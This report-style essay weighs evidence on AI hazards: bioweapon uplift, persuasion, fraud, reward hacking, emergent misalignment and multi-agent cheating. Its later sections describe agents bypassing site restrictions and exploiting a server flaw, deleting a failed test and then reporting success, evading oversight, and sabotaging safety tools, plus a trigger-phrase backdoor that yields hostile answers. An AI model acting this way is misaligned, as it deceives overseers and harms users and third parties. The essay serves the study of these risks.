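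Critics can also point to the historical record. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 biological weapons attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, and the median number of deaths was zero. OpenAI found that much of the sensitive information was already easy to find online, which suggests that other obstacles have done more to prevent attacks. *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports that quite a few scientists consider existing measures sufficient.

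The disagreement is partly about quantities that no uplift trial measures. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model really helps novices, that this help would add a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack costing $1 trillion, and that safeguards would prevent half of the added risk. The safeguards would then be worth

0.2 × 0.0001 × $1 trillion × 0.5 = $10 million a year.

If the added chance of an attack were one in a million, they would be worth only $100,000. A trial can improve the 20% estimate, but not the estimates of how many people would attempt an attack or how many of those would succeed in the later stages.

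The case for acting seems stronger for the narrow safeguards adopted in 2025. Anthropic's classifiers blocked a small class of requests and added only moderate computing costs, and the company could reverse the decision. The same uncertainty would be a much weaker reason for keeping a model from biologists altogether, because far more research would be lost.

A larger trial would provide better evidence and is affordable. METR puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million, compared with about $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another set of biology questions. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the internet group's 6.6% success rate. At the laboratory trial's cost per person, that comes to about $8 million.

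## Hazards that capability tests leave out

When the University of Bath announced that language models posed no existential threat, Iryna Gurevych advised researchers to study other risks, such as fake news, and Harish Tayyar Madabushi also mentioned fraud. A model can contribute to either harm without much reasoning. Other harms depend on what a model tends to do, or on what happens when many people and programs rely on it. Researchers have to get evidence about all of these harms from experiments with ordinary people and records of real use.

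### Persuasion and fake news

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that was trying to change their minds, and rated it again. Compared with a control group, the average conversation moved people by 9.4 points. The researchers also measured how much various changes added:

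| Change | Added persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.9 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

The difference in persuasiveness between the two versions of GPT-4o was larger than the gain expected from a hundredfold increase in compute. Anyone forecasting persuasiveness from model size alone would have missed it.

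Models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims in a conversation, and many of those claims were wrong. In the newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the prompt asked for facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other prompts. Telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors may simply result from making so many claims.

A year later, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with skilled human persuaders. The models beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000. The models' replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human speed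 and message length, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The model's advantage seems to have come mostly from making more claims, which a reasoning test wouldn't measure.

However, when the researchers contacted participants again after a median of ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading would matter less to a campaign that reached voters in the last week before an election.

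Reaching voters is the harder problem. The participants were paid, and most voters may not want a long political discussion with a chatbot. If a campaign gets 2% of voters to have one and each of them moves by 10 points, average opinion across the electorate moves by only 0.2 points.

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues on similar grounds that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown. False stories were already plentiful and cheap to produce, and most people in wealthy democracies see few of them. The people who read many tend to seek them out, so a larger supply would create few new readers. Reliable news also has a much larger audience. To tip the balance toward misinformation, AI would have to increase its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable news.

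Later evidence supports their view that personalised messages add little. But they set aside as "entirely speculative" the possibility that chatbots could form relationships with people and then feed them misinformation, and the later experiments found that conversation makes models considerably more persuasive. Their comparison of audiences also treats every reader alike, although a few thousand people who believe a false story about a rigged election could do harm far out of proportion to their number.

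Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that the large effects people had predicted did not happen. This null result has the same limits as the null results in biology. It is good evidence against a very large effect, but nobody could rerun those elections without AI, so a shift of half a percentage point could decide a close race without anyone being able to attribute it to AI. The 2024 models were also weaker than today's.

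The same standard creates a problem for the Bath researchers. Tayyar Madabushi's policy post ranked fake news and propaganda above hypothetical threats, yet there is little evidence that AI propaganda has changed an election. In tests, models can answer expert questions about viruses and persuade people who agree to talk to them, but it is uncertain whether either ability would lead to serious harm. The two harms differ more in severity, because voters can usually remove a bad government later, whereas nobody can undo a pandemic. A much smaller probability of a pandemic is therefore enough to justify precautions.

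Researchers could learn more from a field trial that offered political conversations with a model to randomly chosen voters. They would compare everyone who received the offer, including those who ignored it, with voters who received no offer. If 5% accepted and their answers shifted by 10 points, the two groups would differ by half a point on average. If answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, the trial would need about 40,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

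### Fraud and impersonation

The evidence that criminals use AI for fraud is stronger, because victims have reported losses. The FBI's 2025 annual report on online crime was the first to count AI-related complaints separately. It recorded more than 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. AARP, an American organisation for older people, says Americans reported losing $20.9 billion to all internet crime that year, so the complaints that mentioned AI accounted for about 4% of the total.

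The average loss in the AI-related complaints was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Investment scams, which tend to take large sums with or without AI, accounted for 71% of the AI-related losses but only 41% of all losses. The higher average therefore doesn't show that AI doubled what criminals could steal from each victim.

Total losses rose 26%, or about $4.3 billion, from 2024. Even if all the AI-related losses were new and would not have happened without AI, they would explain only about a fifth of that rise.

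The FBI says that its count may be too low. Someone who falls for a cloned voice may never learn that it was cloned. As fakes improve, victims may recognise a smaller share of them, so the official count could fall while the crime grows. Other errors may inflate the count, since a complaint can mention AI even when the fraud would have been possible without it.

Cloned voices and fluent messages should help criminals most with impersonation. The FBI put 2025 losses from government impersonation at $798 million. Losses from business email compromise, in which a criminal often poses as a colleague or supplier, were $3 billion. Both totals include cases with and without AI, so they don't measure how much AI has added to losses.

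The most useful next step would be for investigators to examine the messages, recordings and payment trails in a random sample of each year's complaints for signs of AI. If the true share of AI cases were 20%, a sample of 1,000 would estimate it to within about 2.5 percentage points, provided investigators could recognise AI. They would also need to learn how many of the frauds would have happened without AI, using seized equipment and interviews with criminals.

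### Unintended actions and cheating

Some harms come from what a model tends to do, not from a new ability. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, worked around restrictions on data or on its own browsing tool, and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", but it stopped giving models live web access in internal evaluations, as Southern reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

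Submitting a form takes little skill, and testers would hardly count it as a dangerous ability. The problem was that Claude submitted one at the wrong time, on a real site.

These records are strong evidence that such actions happen but weak evidence of how often. A month earlier, Anthropic had searched about 481 million transcripts for more serious cases, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports only four. Dividing four by 481 million would give a misleadingly low rate, because in most of those transcripts Claude probably had no chance to gain such access. An earlier, smaller search had also missed one of the four.

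Cheating, or *reward hacking*, is easier to count. It means passing the check on a task while defeating the task's purpose. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheated across 25 scenarios. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using.

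OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. Differences this large suggest that developers can greatly reduce cheating. But an agent that cheated in 0.8% of runs would still have a 98% chance of cheating at least once in 500 tasks, if ordinary work tempted it as often as the test did.

Capability tests probably miss some hazards, so records of real work are a useful complement. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% included a severe case of the agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% included a severe case of it evading oversight. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests.

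The public collection *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 user-reported incidents, 121 of which an AI classifier rated severe. The collection is useful for finding types of failure, but it can't show how common they are because nobody has verified the reports or counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

Cheating also makes tests of ability less reliable. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer in a file it should not have opened may seem able to solve a problem that it can't. Weak elicitation causes the opposite error, making a model seem less capable than it is.

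Cheating is hard to detect because human reviewers and AI judges both make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds opportunities to cheat into its tasks, so that a program can detect when a model takes one. Researchers could do the same in a random sample of real work, with the users' consent, and report the share of opportunities each model takes, which would make results from different companies comparable.

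### Emergent misalignment

A model's propensities can also change after its developer has tested it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the resulting model's answers were harmful or hostile, such as saying that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

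The same flawed code did not produce this effect when the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model seems to have learned something general about the kind of assistant it was, though the experiment can't establish exactly what.

In another version, the flawed code appeared in training only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The trained model misbehaved on other topics mainly when the phrase was present, so an ordinary safety test would probably have missed the problem.

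Here, unlike in the 2022 definition, "emergent" refers to broad misbehaviour that arises from narrow training. Betley's team compared a model before and after a small amount of further training, which did not change its size. The result was unexpected, but it is not evidence that abilities jump with scale.

Researchers later found a similar effect in training closer to ordinary development. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a 2025 experiment at Anthropic in which a model was given information about ways to cheat, then trained on the company's real coding tasks. It began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do either. The experiment links cheating on code, which may seem minor, to more serious misbehaviour.

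Some evaluations have started to test for the effect, including *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026). These experiments are well controlled, but they used training material that was deliberately bad or set up to encourage cheating, so they can't show how often a company would cause the same problem by accident when fine-tuning a model on its own customer records. To find out, researchers could collect several hundred real fine-tuning datasets, train a model on each, and ask every model the same broad set of questions before and after training.

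### Where the evidence is thinnest

Most tests examine one model at a time, but companies increasingly use groups of agents that read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

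The number of agents that see each cheat could affect whether cheating spreads. Suppose each cheat is visible to *d* other agents, who each copy it with probability 0.44. One cheat leads to an average of 0.44*d* new ones. If *d* is 2, that average is 0.88, and the cheating tends to die out. If *d* is 3, it is 1.32, and a single cheat leads to about 16 new ones at the tenth step alone. Real networks overlap, so these numbers are only illustrative, but adding one connection per agent could sharply change a group's behaviour while every model in it stayed the same. Such a change is closer to Anderson's idea of emergence, which compares a whole with its parts, than to the 2022 definition.

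Vaid's experiments are large and give good causal evidence, but they cover only one kind of misbehaviour. Real incidents are harder to study. When METR (2026) investigated one involving many OpenAI agents, it had over a thousand extremely long transcripts to review and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Much less is known about agents that run for weeks with access to real accounts, money or servers. Suppose such an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something seriously harmful each day, or 31% over a year. To have a 95% chance of seeing this happen, testers would need about 3,000 days of running time, for example by running 100 agents for a month. Running 3,000 one-day tests would not replace these longer runs if the danger grows as an agent builds up memories and permissions.

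Emotional reliance on chatbots also develops slowly. In a 2025 trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, about 1,000 people used a chatbot for four weeks, and those who used it most tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so the result may partly reflect lonely people using chatbots more. Four weeks is also short compared with a relationship that lasts months or years.

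An institution depends on AI when it can no longer do its work without it. Adoption figures don't measure this, because an office may use AI every day and still manage well when the AI fails. Accounts of gradual disempowerment assume that such dependence will become deep and hard to reverse, but there is no standard way to measure it. Hospitals, banks and government offices could hold regular exercises in which staff work without AI for a day, and record the delays and errors. If these increased each year, that would be direct evidence of growing dependence.

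This table ranks the four hazards. The rankings are judgements, and someone who gave more weight to harm that is already happening would rank emotional reliance higher.

| Hazard | Severity (1 = worst) | How little is known (1 = least known) | Most useful study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-running agents with real access | 1 | 2 | Trials lasting months on copies of real systems, with planted chances to misbehave |
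| Many agents interacting | 2 | 4 | Tests of whole teams that vary who can see whose work |
| Institutions' dependence on AI | 3 | 1 | Yearly exercises without AI |
| Emotional reliance | 4 | 3 | Paying a random half of heavy users to stop for three months |

Long-running agents are the most severe of these hazards because they combine several conditions for loss of control, and because some of the damage they could do, such as destroying records or moving money, may be irreversible. Groups of agents could cause similar damage and spread it, but disconnecting them from each other may be enough to stop it. Dependence on AI would usually cause harm only when something else failed, though it could turn a short outage into a crisis. Emotional reliance can devastate an individual, but it is less likely to bring down many institutions at once.

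Dependence is the least understood because researchers have no agreed way to measure it. For long-running agents, they at least have records of shorter tasks, but the companies that run the agents hold most of the data. Researchers have studied emotional reliance in trials lasting weeks and interacting agents in large controlled experiments. If research money is limited, work on long-running agents should come first, since they rank near the top on both counts. Exercises without AI should come next because they are cheap and could start now, before staff forget how to do the work themselves.
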